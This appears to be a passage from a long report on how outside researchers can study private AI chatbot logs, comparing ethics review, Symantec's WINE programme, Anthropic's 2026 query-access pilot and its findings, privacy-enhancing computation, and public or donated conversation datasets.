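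The second study tested whether someone could slip security weaknesses into open-source software. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking them first. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting, but the researchers withdrew it after protests. During peer review, they had followed advice to consult their university's board. The board decided that the study did not involve human subjects, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues.

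The Menlo Report's test of possible harm would have identified both the developers, who spent time on bad code without having agreed to an experiment, and Linux users, who would have been at risk if a weakness had got through.

Unlike both cases, a study of existing AI logs doesn't make anyone's computer do anything or deceive anyone. Its main dangers are that it could expose what the logs contain and that others could use the findings to cause harm.

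### What conferences require

In computer science, researchers publish their most important work at conferences, so the committees that select papers can enforce ethical standards by rejecting papers that violate them. Finn and Shilton think this is the main way the Menlo Report has influence. Starting in 2009, when two of the report's authors were on its committee, the Internet Measurement Conference required authors to consider ethics. In 2019 it directed them to the Menlo Report for ethical principles and to Allman and Paxson for guidance on sharing data.

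The big security conferences were slower. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) read 99 calls for papers from the four leading ones. The first to mention ethics was from 2013, but none cited the Menlo Report until 2022, a decade after its publication. Two of the four conferences also set up research ethics committees in 2022 to examine papers that reviewers have flagged. Nine of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux study when explaining the growing concern with ethics. One thought the study had only sped up a change already under way.

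The strictest rules came from USENIX, an association that runs one of the four conferences. USENIX required every paper at its 2025 security conference to discuss ethics, even those on pure cryptography. The requirement surprised many authors, and the conference rejected more than 20% of first-round papers, mainly because the ethics section was missing. For 2026, USENIX asked for an appendix of up to one page covering everyone the research might affect, including companies and the research team. Authors had to give separate justifications for doing the study and for publishing it, and approval from a university board was not a substitute.

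These rules were unpopular. One conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted copying from other papers or using a language model to write the section. In July 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) dropped the requirement for the 2027 conference. It still strongly encourages an ethics appendix, and the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX now expects established methods to need little discussion, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or serious risks. A first study of private chatbot conversations would probably raise such risks.

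A more basic flaw in conference review is that it happens after the research. By the time the SIGCOMM committee read about Encore, the browsers had already made their requests. Narayanan and Zevenbergen add that the committees rarely include ethics experts and don't build up experience because they disband after each conference.

Some of these problems are easier to fix for AI logs. The Encore and Linux researchers could start without anyone's permission, but researchers who want a company's logs can't start until someone releases them. An independent review could take place at that point, before anyone outside the company reads a conversation.

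### Reviewing a study of 250,000 conversations

Suppose a university team wants to study emotional dependence on a chatbot. The company that runs it offers 250,000 conversations from 30,000 accounts over six months. The team will look for signs such as users giving up friends for the chatbot or panicking when it is unavailable, and check whether the chatbot's replies encourage this. Dependence develops over time, so the team needs to know which conversations came from the same account. The company replaces each account name with a random code.

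#### Respect for persons

The company's terms of service let it use conversations "to improve our services". Users who accepted these terms did not agree to a university study of their emotional lives, and under the Menlo Report consent to one purpose doesn't cover another. The team must therefore ask the users for consent or apply for a waiver. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues list the four conditions for a waiver that US rules set in 2012. The table compares the chatbot study with their example of a study that may need a waiver, which models traffic on a major internet link.

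| Condition for a waiver | Traffic on a major link | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The study involves no more than minimal risk | Plausible if the team sees only headers with replaced addresses | Doubtful, because the text may describe illness, affairs or self-harm |
| The waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare | Plausible if the operator already records the traffic | Depends on what the company promised its users |
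| The study would be impracticable without a waiver | Yes: nobody can identify and contact millions of users | Hard to argue, because the company can message every account holder |
| Where appropriate, people receive information afterwards | Rarely possible | Easy, through a notice in the app |

Network research is a weak precedent here because its researchers often had no way to ask people for consent, while a chatbot company can contact nearly every user. The team's better argument is that the most dependent users might refuse or ignore the request, which would skew the results. A board may or may not agree that this makes the study impracticable. The current US rule also has a fifth condition, which is that the study could not practicably be done with data that don't identify anyone.

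As a compromise, the team could notify all 30,000 users, give them a month to opt out, and seek a waiver of consent for the rest. It could also ask a few hundred volunteers for full consent and interview them to check whether the signs it finds in the text indicate dependence.

#### People named in the conversations

Users will write about partners, parents and colleagues. A user's consent can't cover these people, and the team can't easily ask for theirs, because a message to a former partner, for example, would reveal that the user had been discussing them with a chatbot. The team can instead remove names and places before anyone reads the text, record nothing about third parties that the study doesn't need, and avoid quoting passages that a partner might recognise. The board has to decide whether these steps reduce the risk to third parties enough.

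#### Minors

Parents normally give consent for a child, but asking a parent could expose conversations that the child had kept private, perhaps about that parent. The simplest course is to exclude every account held by someone under 18. Some children will have lied about their age, so the team also needs a rule for removing accounts when the text suggests that the user is a child, for example through repeated mentions of homework.

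The principle of justice complicates this. If the team leaves out minors, it protects their privacy but learns nothing about a group that may be particularly vulnerable. Excluding them from the first study is reasonable if a second study, with parental consent and the children's agreement, is realistic. The team should also ask how the company chose the conversations. If they all came from the free version because paying customers had better privacy terms, poorer users would bear most of the risk of research that benefits everyone.

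#### Findings that call for action

With this many conversations, the team may well find a user who describes a plan for suicide. The team knows only the user's random code, so it can't contact them, but the company can if it has kept the key that links codes to accounts. The Menlo Report's advice to prepare a list of contacts applies here. Before the study begins, the team and the company should agree on which signs require a report, who receives it and how quickly they must act.

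Old records make this harder, because a message about a crisis five months ago may come too late and may distress somebody who then learns that strangers have read their conversations. In its reply to the public comments, the Department agreed to add the harm of notifying people to the risks that researchers consider. A general notice to all users before the study is preferable. The company could instead contact the user through its normal safety service without mentioning the study, but that would conceal the research from the person it affected.

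The team may also discover a fault in the chatbot, such as a tendency to discourage users from seeing friends. Security researchers normally report a weakness privately to the manufacturer and allow time for repairs before they publish. This works because most manufacturers want to fix the weakness. But a chatbot company that earns more when users stay longer may not regard dependence as a fault, and a competitor could use the findings to make its own product harder to leave. The team could publish how often the problem occurs and what harm it does, but withhold the exact wording that keeps users talking.

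#### Law and public interest

A review board's waiver of consent applies only to the ethics rules. Privacy and wiretapping laws may still require permission from the people communicating, so the team needs separate legal advice. Openness means publishing how the company selected the data, what the team removed, who reviewed the study and what conditions the reviewers set. It also means publishing the results even if they embarrass the company.

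### Objections and replies

Critics of outside review often say that the boards would not look at much of this research. A board might exempt the 250,000 conversations once the names were removed, as New York University's board did with the Ash study. The Encore and Linux cases suggest that a board can also miss the main danger in a study it does review. Finn and Shilton heard of boards that approved possibly illegal research, and of others that made good research difficult by banning the recording of any identifying details.

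These failures are good evidence against relying on university boards alone, but they don't show that outside review is useless, because other outsiders saw the problem in both disputed cases. A reviewing body for AI logs could include people who understand the technology, and could examine every request for private text, even text without names. USENIX set a precedent in its call for papers for 2013 by asking authors whether an ethics board had reviewed their use of non-public data about people, "even anonymized data".

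A second complaint is that the rules are unfair to outside researchers. The Common Rule covers federally funded research, and universities generally apply similar requirements to their other studies, but a company that pays for its own research usually doesn't need a review board's approval. The chatbot company could study the same conversations without asking anyone and publish only the results it likes. Strict rules for outsiders might do little to protect users while delaying the researchers most likely to criticise the company.

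Part of the difference is justified, because giving the conversations to a university exposes them to more people and more computers. Supporters of common rules want to remove the rest by holding companies to the same standard. The Menlo Report is written for both corporate and academic researchers, and conferences apply their rules to both. But a company can avoid conference rules by publishing on its own website. Until a law or a binding agreement covers internal studies, the complaint is reasonable, and it is a reason to review outside projects quickly.

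The hardest objection to answer is that principles change little without enforcement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024. They found that 839 did not discuss ethics and only 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name. Ethics was less neglected than these figures suggest, because most of the 839 papers dealt with theory, proofs, system designs or ways of finding weaknesses, and 251 papers discussed at least one of the report's principles, usually without naming the report. Still, only 11 papers mentioned protecting vulnerable people, who would be a central concern in a study of emotional dependence.

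Authors and reviewers who take the principles seriously may still disagree about what they require. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Their interviewees also found the Menlo Report hard to act on and too focused on the specific problems of its time.

Contracts could provide the missing enforcement. A repository or company could release logs only after an independent review and write the reviewers' conditions into its contract with the researcher. A researcher who ignored the plan for suicidal users, for example, would breach the contract and could lose access. PREDICT had similar review boards and contracts, but the data provider sat on the boards.

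An AI company with such a seat could cite its users' privacy to reject the dependence study when it really feared the results, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was sincere. The company should be able to give evidence about risks to its users, but people outside the company should make the decision and publish their reasons.

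## The case for letting researchers query logs that stay with the company

Repositories and ethics boards both deal with the risks of handing private records to outsiders. Supporters of query access would instead keep the records with the company and let outsiders choose which queries it runs on them. For example, a researcher could learn how many invoicing agents sent unchecked demands, but would not see the record of Dana Reyes's debt.

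Query access leaves researchers with no copies to lose, whereas PREDICT's researchers downloaded data and promised to destroy it later. It also lets them study far more text than a company would release, because software can process 250,000 conversations without any outsider reading them. However, researchers depend on the company, which supplies the records and the tool and can close the programme, and they have to trust counts of conversations they can't see.

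### Symantec's WINE programme

By 2011, Symantec, the company behind Norton antivirus software, was trying a version of this in network security, offering academics access to its records through the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE). Shou, who worked at Symantec, explained in *Ethical Considerations of Sharing Data for Cybersecurity Research* why the company preferred this to a repository. Repositories rely on donated data, and the companies with the most useful data often regard it as a competitive advantage. Providers could also withdraw a dataset from PREDICT, and then nobody could repeat the experiments that had used it.

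*Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research* (Dumitras and Shou, 2011) describes five datasets. They covered file downloads on 50 million machines, virus and intrusion alerts from 130 million machines, spam sent to 2.5 million decoy accounts, the reputations of 10 million web domains, and samples of malicious software. The download records came from customers who agreed to share them in exchange for a list of reputable files.

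Academics who wanted to use WINE submitted proposals to a board of senior researchers from inside and outside Symantec, which assessed them. Successful applicants signed a non-disclosure agreement that allowed publication (Shou and Dumitraș, *Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE)*). They accepted all liability for their use of the data and gave Symantec copies of their work for internal use, but they normally owned the results. They also paid a fee and worked at a Symantec site in California or Virginia (Dumitraș and Neamtiu, 2011, *Experimental Challenges in Cyber Security*). Symantec planned to freeze a copy of the data for each project, along with a record of every step, so that a second team could repeat the work on the same data.

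WINE gave researchers more access than a query-only system would, because visitors could see the raw data on site. Shou argued that a company can more easily enforce its rules and judge a visitor's motives in its own building, and that academics rarely have a reason to identify people in the data. Shou conceded that limiting access this way conflicts with openness and peer review.

#### The zero-day study

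WINE's records let researchers measure zero-day attacks, which exploit a software weakness before anyone has publicly disclosed it. These attacks are hard to study because defenders usually start collecting data only after they discover one. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) worked backwards from weaknesses that had since become public.

1. They looked up which of Symantec's virus signatures detected attacks on each weakness.
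2. The antivirus alerts showed which files had set off those signatures. Each file had a hash, a short code computed from its contents.
3. They searched for the same hashes in download records from 11 million machines, which went back to February 2008.
4. If anyone had downloaded a file before the disclosure date, they counted the weakness as a zero-day.

They found 18 such weaknesses, 11 of which had not appeared on lists of zero-days. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 weaknesses reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, so a small sample would probably have missed them.

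Symantec collected the download records to rate the reputation of unfamiliar files. The records were also useful for reconstructing old attacks, because they included malicious files that nobody had recognised at the time. Similarly, researchers who discover a new kind of failure in an AI agent could search old logs to find out when the failure started.

The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, often because the attack came through a web page or because the malicious file changed from one machine to the next. The results are good evidence that the records were valuable, but weaker evidence that outsiders could use them well, because Bilge and Dumitras both worked at Symantec.

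#### How WINE ended

It is unclear when or why Symantec closed WINE. *The Shape of Alerts* (2018) used WINE's records to test a way of detecting malicious software, but those records ended in 2013. The method cut false alarms from about 1 million to 110,000 and still detected 107,000 of the 137,000 malicious files. In 2019, Moore and colleagues wrote about WINE in the past tense. They say that programmes of this kind have struggled to meet demand and "are often short-lived". One likely reason is that every project needs a desk, computing time and staff at a company whose main business is something else.

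### Companies' own usage reports

AI companies already query their own logs and publish some of the results. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) tracked how people used Claude across the economy during one week in February. In another report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to see whether users without formal programming experience could direct an agent through complex work.

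Other developers have published similar research. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI staff and academic economists used automated classifiers to sort messages from more than a million conversations by topic and purpose. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers used 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to estimate which occupations involve the tasks people bring to it.

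These reports draw on real use at a scale outsiders can't match, but the company decides what to ask and whether to publish the answer. OpenAI's new embedded assessments resemble WINE more closely, because outsiders work on the company's premises, but only four organisations take part.

Supporters of query access want outsiders to be able to use the companies' own analysis tools. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio.

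### How Anthropic Insights works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people use Claude to recover money owed to them. The study is invented, but its steps follow Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from one of its products over a fixed period.
2. The researcher writes a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. One might offer fixed choices: is the message to the debtor friendly, firm or threatening, or is there no message? Another might be open-ended: why does the user say the money is owed? An ordinary program can handle simple facts, such as how many messages the user sent.
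3. Claude reads each conversation and answers every question about it.
4. The system counts the fixed-choice and numerical answers.
5. Open-ended answers need grouping first. The system turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A method called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, or clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats this until the groups settle.
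6. Claude writes a name and a short description for each cluster, such as "landlords who have kept a deposit".
7. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, or merges small clusters together. Counting accounts matters because one person might have had 200 conversations about the same deposit.
8. Anthropic's staff check the descriptions, and the researcher receives them with the size of each cluster. The researcher also gets tables that relate one question to another, for example how often threatening messages came from long conversations.

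The output contains counts and descriptions of groups, but no individual records. Anthropic says its own staff don't see the underlying conversations either when they use the tool for research.

### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three partners it had chosen: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, and METR received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code. All the conversations took place in April and May.

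The samples included only people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and businesses that build products on its models through its programming interface (API). The invoicing agent is that kind of product, so a similar agent built on Claude would have been left out. For Claude Code, Anthropic also limited the sample to users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

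Each team drafted its questions with technical help from Anthropic, then tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Once the questions were final, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them, and Anthropic ran them on Claude users' data. Staff examined every open-ended cluster before release and withheld a small share. The teams then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first draft.

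The contracts let Anthropic review drafts on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the teams had described the tool.

| | WINE | Anthropic's pilot |
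|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Academics whose proposals passed an advisory board | Three groups that Anthropic selected |
| What researchers saw | Raw records, on site | Descriptions of clusters, counts and tables |
| Who ran the analysis | The researchers, on Symantec's machines | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The researchers paid a fee | Anthropic paid for running the questions |
| How others could check the work | By repeating the experiment on a frozen copy of the data | By reanalysing the aggregate results, which Anthropic published |

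The last row describes a real loss for verification. Anyone can download the pilot's results and check a team's statistics for mistakes, but they can't use the same conversations to investigate a better question. Even a second run on the same conversations would produce somewhat different clusters.

The results came out in August 2026. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. An independent laboratory at Imperial College London audited the privacy protections before publication.

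### What the three teams found

#### Stanford

Of the three teams, only Stanford's has published a full paper. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where the work goes wrong. They addressed the first question by sorting tasks into four tiers based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it, and how much damage it might do.

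| Tier | Score | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral: private and easy to undo | 0 | 20% |
| Operational: moderate stakes, often within a team | 1 | 24% |
| Consequential: affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could be costly | 2 | 44% |
| High-stakes: irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects | 3 | 12% |

The average score, weighted by each score's share, is about 1.5. Shao and colleagues also calculated this average for each subject area. It was highest for legal and financial guidance, at 2.14, and lowest for academic coursework, at 1.06.

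The two upper tiers add up to 56%, which Anthropic's summary describes as "over half of Claude conversations". But the shares in the table exclude conversations with no task to assess, which made up 34% of the total. With those included, people brought consequential or high-stakes work to Claude in about 37% of all conversations. That is still a large share, and it counts against earlier research suggesting that people keep such work for themselves.

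People seemed to take more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and 13% of users took Claude's output unchanged, compared with 21%. Overall, the user led the work in 72% of conversations. Friction, such as a misunderstood request, arose in 49.7%, and users usually tried to recover from it.

Shao and colleagues conclude that "the workforce" is actively engaging with AI, but their sample doesn't support a claim that broad. The study excludes the Team and Enterprise plans, so it covers people who use personal accounts for work and misses many whose employers provide the software. The logs also end with the conversation, so they don't show whether someone who copied a contract from Claude later rewrote it or signed it without reading it.

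#### Oxford

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its preliminary results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

These patterns don't show that Claude's behaviour caused the feelings. A user's cheerfulness may lead Claude to reply more warmly. Claude also judged both the user's mood and its own conduct from the same text, so a habit in how it reads text could make them seem related.

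#### METR

METR is estimating how much time programming agents save, and its results are preliminary too. It has Claude read a session and estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, then compares that with the time the person actually spent. The sample included sessions from before and after Anthropic released a new model, and the results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

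METR tested Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation. This supports comparisons between models better than it supports any absolute figure. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speedup from AI would be double the real one.

METR had already tried a similar method on its own staff. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees and estimated that the employees completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without the tool. METR treated this estimate as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. METR had the transcripts themselves for that study, but in the pilot it has only Anthropic's aggregate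 results.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page about the pilot still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. Until they appear, outsiders can examine the published aggregate data but not the teams' full methods.

### Errors that nobody can see

Anthropic acknowledges the tool's weaknesses. The most serious is that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and no one can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's own researchers rewrite their questions many times over several weeks to deal with this. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

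WildChat was meant to solve this problem, since researchers can read its conversations and compare them with the tool's answers. But it contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic deleted all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error. Probably no one could have confirmed the error, because no one could read the conversations.

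Stanford's preparations show how little checking this allows. For each question, the team labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared its labels with a Claude model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the questions until they matched 100% of the time on those same conversations.

That final figure is weak evidence, because the team tested the questions on the same conversations it had used to improve them. Even 10 correct answers out of 10 on new conversations would be modest evidence, since a question that is right 74% of the time would get all 10 right about once in 20 attempts (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

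Stanford next ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories. It used normalised entropy,

H / log K, where H = −Σ p log p,

in which K is the number of categories and p is the share of conversations in each. The measure is 0 if every conversation falls into one category and 1 if all the categories are the same size. Task criticality scored 0.75. This shows that the question separates conversations into different categories, but not that it puts them in the right ones. If Claude had picked its answers at random, the score would have been close to 1.

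### A bias towards finding harm

Questions about harm are especially prone to error. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time, however small. The system then groups these faults into clusters, and the results greatly overstate how often things go wrong.

The descriptions can exaggerate further because Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer cluster names that describe harmful behaviour clearly. This helps its staff notice real problems, but ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a reply that agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends giving every such question a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first. It strongly advises against using open-ended clusters to measure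 how often a harm occurs.

When Anthropic checked the system by hand, only about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic has not done the same validation for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the ones safety researchers most want to ask, and it warns researchers not to cite the 3% figure for them.

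This bias makes Anthropic's product look worse, so the company probably did not introduce it to protect itself. The bias could still help the company in a dispute. If an outside team reported that Claude often encouraged delusions, Anthropic could reply that its tool exaggerates harm, and the team would have no conversations to show in response.

Cluster sizes are also imprecise for more ordinary reasons. Claude may describe the same behaviour in several ways, which splits it across clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Minimum cluster sizes hide rare events. Fixed-choice questions are better for measuring how common something is, but researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

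### Time, cost and the choice of partners

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. Publication came six months after the first partnerships, and two of the three studies were still unfinished afterward. Stanford's data alone contained 891 clusters. Reviewing that much data manually is manageable for three teams but would be difficult for 30. WINE also struggled to meet demand, even though its visitors ran their own experiments.

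Cost also affects who gets access. Anthropic says it chose groups with expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough first version. That is reasonable for a trial, but a permanent programme run this way would again rely on the personal contacts that repositories such as IMPACT were supposed to replace. The freedom to publish is also worth less if the company chooses the researchers, because a group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest, but has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme. An outside board could choose the projects, as WINE's partly external board did.

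Some studies would not fit the tool even with a fair selection process. The study of emotional dependence in the previous section needed to follow 30,000 accounts over six months. Anthropic's pilot used separate random samples from short periods, and its privacy analysis assumes that nobody follows users over time. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider that analysis before supporting such research. With the current tool, researchers could count conversations in which people seem distressed when Claude is unavailable, but they couldn't tell whether the same people had been getting worse.

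### Running outsiders' own code

Many of these problems arise because Anthropic provides the analysis tool as well as the data. Supporters of query access reply that outsiders could write their own programs to run on data that stay with the company. The company would then have less influence over how researchers frame a question. Researchers could also analyze the conversations with a different model, so that Claude would not have to evaluate its own output, or use two models and examine where their results differ.

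Network security researchers were working on this before chatbots became common. IMPACT lists FIDES, a project by the research company Galois. FIDES keeps a dataset encrypted for as long as the dataset exists. The data's owner specifies which uses are acceptable, the researcher specifies what the study needs, and software turns both into technical limits on what the researcher can do. PREDICT set limits through a written contract instead.

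Moore and colleagues mention two techniques for analysing data without showing anyone the raw data. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip where a program can use data that stays hidden even from the machine's owner. Multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result, such as a total, without revealing their own figures to one another. With either technique, researchers might compare how often agents from rival developers make the same mistake, although the calculations would be harder if a language model had to read every conversation.

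OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for remote analysis, has applied the idea to AI. Beers and Toner describe two cases in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In the first, outside researchers studied social media companies' recommendation algorithms for the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against violent extremism online. In this kind of arrangement, a researcher writes code using artificial data in the same format as the real data. The company inspects the code, runs it on the real records and returns the result. The second case, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, was about evaluating AI models. Neither case involved chatbot logs, but the first is similar because recommendation algorithms respond to people's behaviour.

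Running outside researchers' code creates a security problem that Anthropic's pilot largely avoided. Researchers in the pilot never ran anything themselves, so a dishonest one could do little except propose a misleading question. But someone could write a program that hides pieces of a conversation in what looks like a table of numbers, so both the code and its output need to be inspected. As with ethics review, the company could cite privacy to block a study it feared, so an independent reviewer should decide what to allow, or at least hear appeals against the company's decisions.

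Code written on artificial data may also fail on real conversations, just as some questions that worked on WildChat did. Data donation could help if the donors also let the company include the same chats in the study. The researchers could then read those chats to check the program's answers and whether the company's version was complete. Even with a skewed group of donors, this would be a better test than 10 conversations from another chatbot.

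## The case for access that does not depend on company consent

Repositories, ethics boards and query tools all leave the company free to refuse. Providers chose what went into PREDICT, Symantec closed WINE, and Anthropic picked the three groups in its pilot. Some researchers argue that a study the company could have refused isn't independent oversight, even if the company agreed to it. Readers of a published study can't tell which other studies the company turned down.

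The companies' own usage reports are no easier to check. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it."

Outside researchers can get data without a company's consent if users share their own conversations or a law requires the company to open its records.

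### Researchers who run their own chatbots

The researchers behind the WildChat dataset offered the public free chatbots and recorded the conversations. According to Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the dataset, they put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and connected one to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that visitors could chat only after agreeing that the researchers could collect, use and possibly release their conversations.

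The first release, described in *WildChat*, contained 1 million conversations. A larger release covers April 2023 to July 2025. Each conversation comes with its time, language, moderation results, country and state, and a hash of the user's IP address. These details allow specific studies, such as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used 37,845 conversations from that country.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* has a similar origin. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The conversations took place on two public websites: a demonstration of the open model Vicuna, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models.

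Both projects collected logs without asking an AI company for them. The researchers put their own service between the user and the model and recorded what passed through it, much as a university can record the traffic on its own network. WildChat needed access to OpenAI's models, but it got that access through the same programming interface that other software makers use.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. Anyone can read the results. Another team could also download the same conversations and dispute the labels one by one, which nobody can do with the results of Anthropic's pilot.

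Open data also let outsiders find faults in the dataset. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in WildChat's daily conversations and IP addresses late in the period the dataset covers. Much of this activity didn't look like conversation, so the paper's analysis stops at September 2024. The analysis also leaves out 677,000 conversations from 3,099 hashed addresses that many people had probably shared. If a company published only totals, outsiders would have no way to notice that a burst of automated traffic had distorted them.

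### Shared links and donated histories

Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used these links to collect 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude without the companies' help. It found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

Yan and colleagues, who built the ShareChat dataset, list four weaknesses in earlier datasets such as WildChat. A plain research website lacks the tools of the real product, the records leave out features such as source citations, the conversations are short, and people who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently. ShareChat's conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They come from the real products, and users shared them afterwards. But someone who posts a link for friends has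 not agreed to take part in a study. Under the Menlo Report's principle that consent to one use doesn't cover another, a review board would have to decide whether public posting is enough. Yan and colleagues had their board's approval.

In data donation, researchers ask users directly for their data. In the study of emotional dependence from the section on ethics, a donor would download their chat history, delete anything they wanted to keep private, and upload the rest to the university. In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so a company generally can't refuse the download. Some projects use software instead. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), for example, describes a plugin that people use to contribute chats to a public collection.

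Nicholas's view that donation raises few privacy problems is right for donors, who know what their history contains and can leave parts out, but less clearly right for people like Dana Reyes, who appear in someone else's conversations.

Data donation still requires some tolerance from the company. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. An AI company could also block an extension, or leave useful fields out of the file that users download.

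Donated collections used to be small, and for some products they still are. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts from two AI companion services, Replika and Character.AI. Users had donated 553 transcripts, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. The transcripts also lacked the settings that users or the companies had chosen for each companion, so a researcher couldn't always tell whether a reply came from the model's usual behavior or from a user's instructions.

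Paid panels are much bigger. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people, covering July 2025 to June 2026. That is more than OpenAI staff and their academic colleagues sorted for *How People Use ChatGPT*.

Rutgers doesn't sell a chatbot, so it can use the panel to study questions that a company may not want to ask. For example, it found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations. But the university publishes only totals, not the conversations, so other researchers can't check its classifier against the text either.

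### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, a 2026 project that Reuel leads with Shayne Longpre, combines seven existing datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and collections of shared links. According to Guo, it contains 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Researchers label each conversation using a common list of 145 features, such as its subject, what the user wanted and whether the content was sensitive. They release the labels without the raw chats.

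The best-known result concerns what company reports leave out. The Observatory's researchers applied the filter from Anthropic's reports on work and the economy to their own collection, and it removed 48% of the conversations. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest that summarises Guo's article, gives these figures for what the conversations contained:

| Content | Conversations that the filter removed | Anthropic's analysis |
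|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The digest doesn't define the last column. If it covers the conversations that the filter kept, sexual content appeared in about 9.3% of the whole collection (0.48 × 16.7 + 0.52 × 2.4), nearly four times the 2.4% in the filtered data.

A report on work has good reason to drop conversations about other things, so the filter isn't evidence of concealment. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions. But when the company's reports are the main public source, anyone else will struggle to study the subjects they exclude. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) raises a similar suspicion that companies may have counted erotic conversations under a broad heading such as content creation.

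The Observatory's comparisons between chatbots are weaker. Its researchers found more programming with Anthropic's models, more homework with ChatGPT, more role-play with Gemini, and more news, politics and misinformation with Grok. But at least some of the Grok conversations came from shared links, and people may be more likely to share an argument about politics than a request for a recipe. Grok's results could therefore reflect which conversations people share as much as how they use the chatbot.

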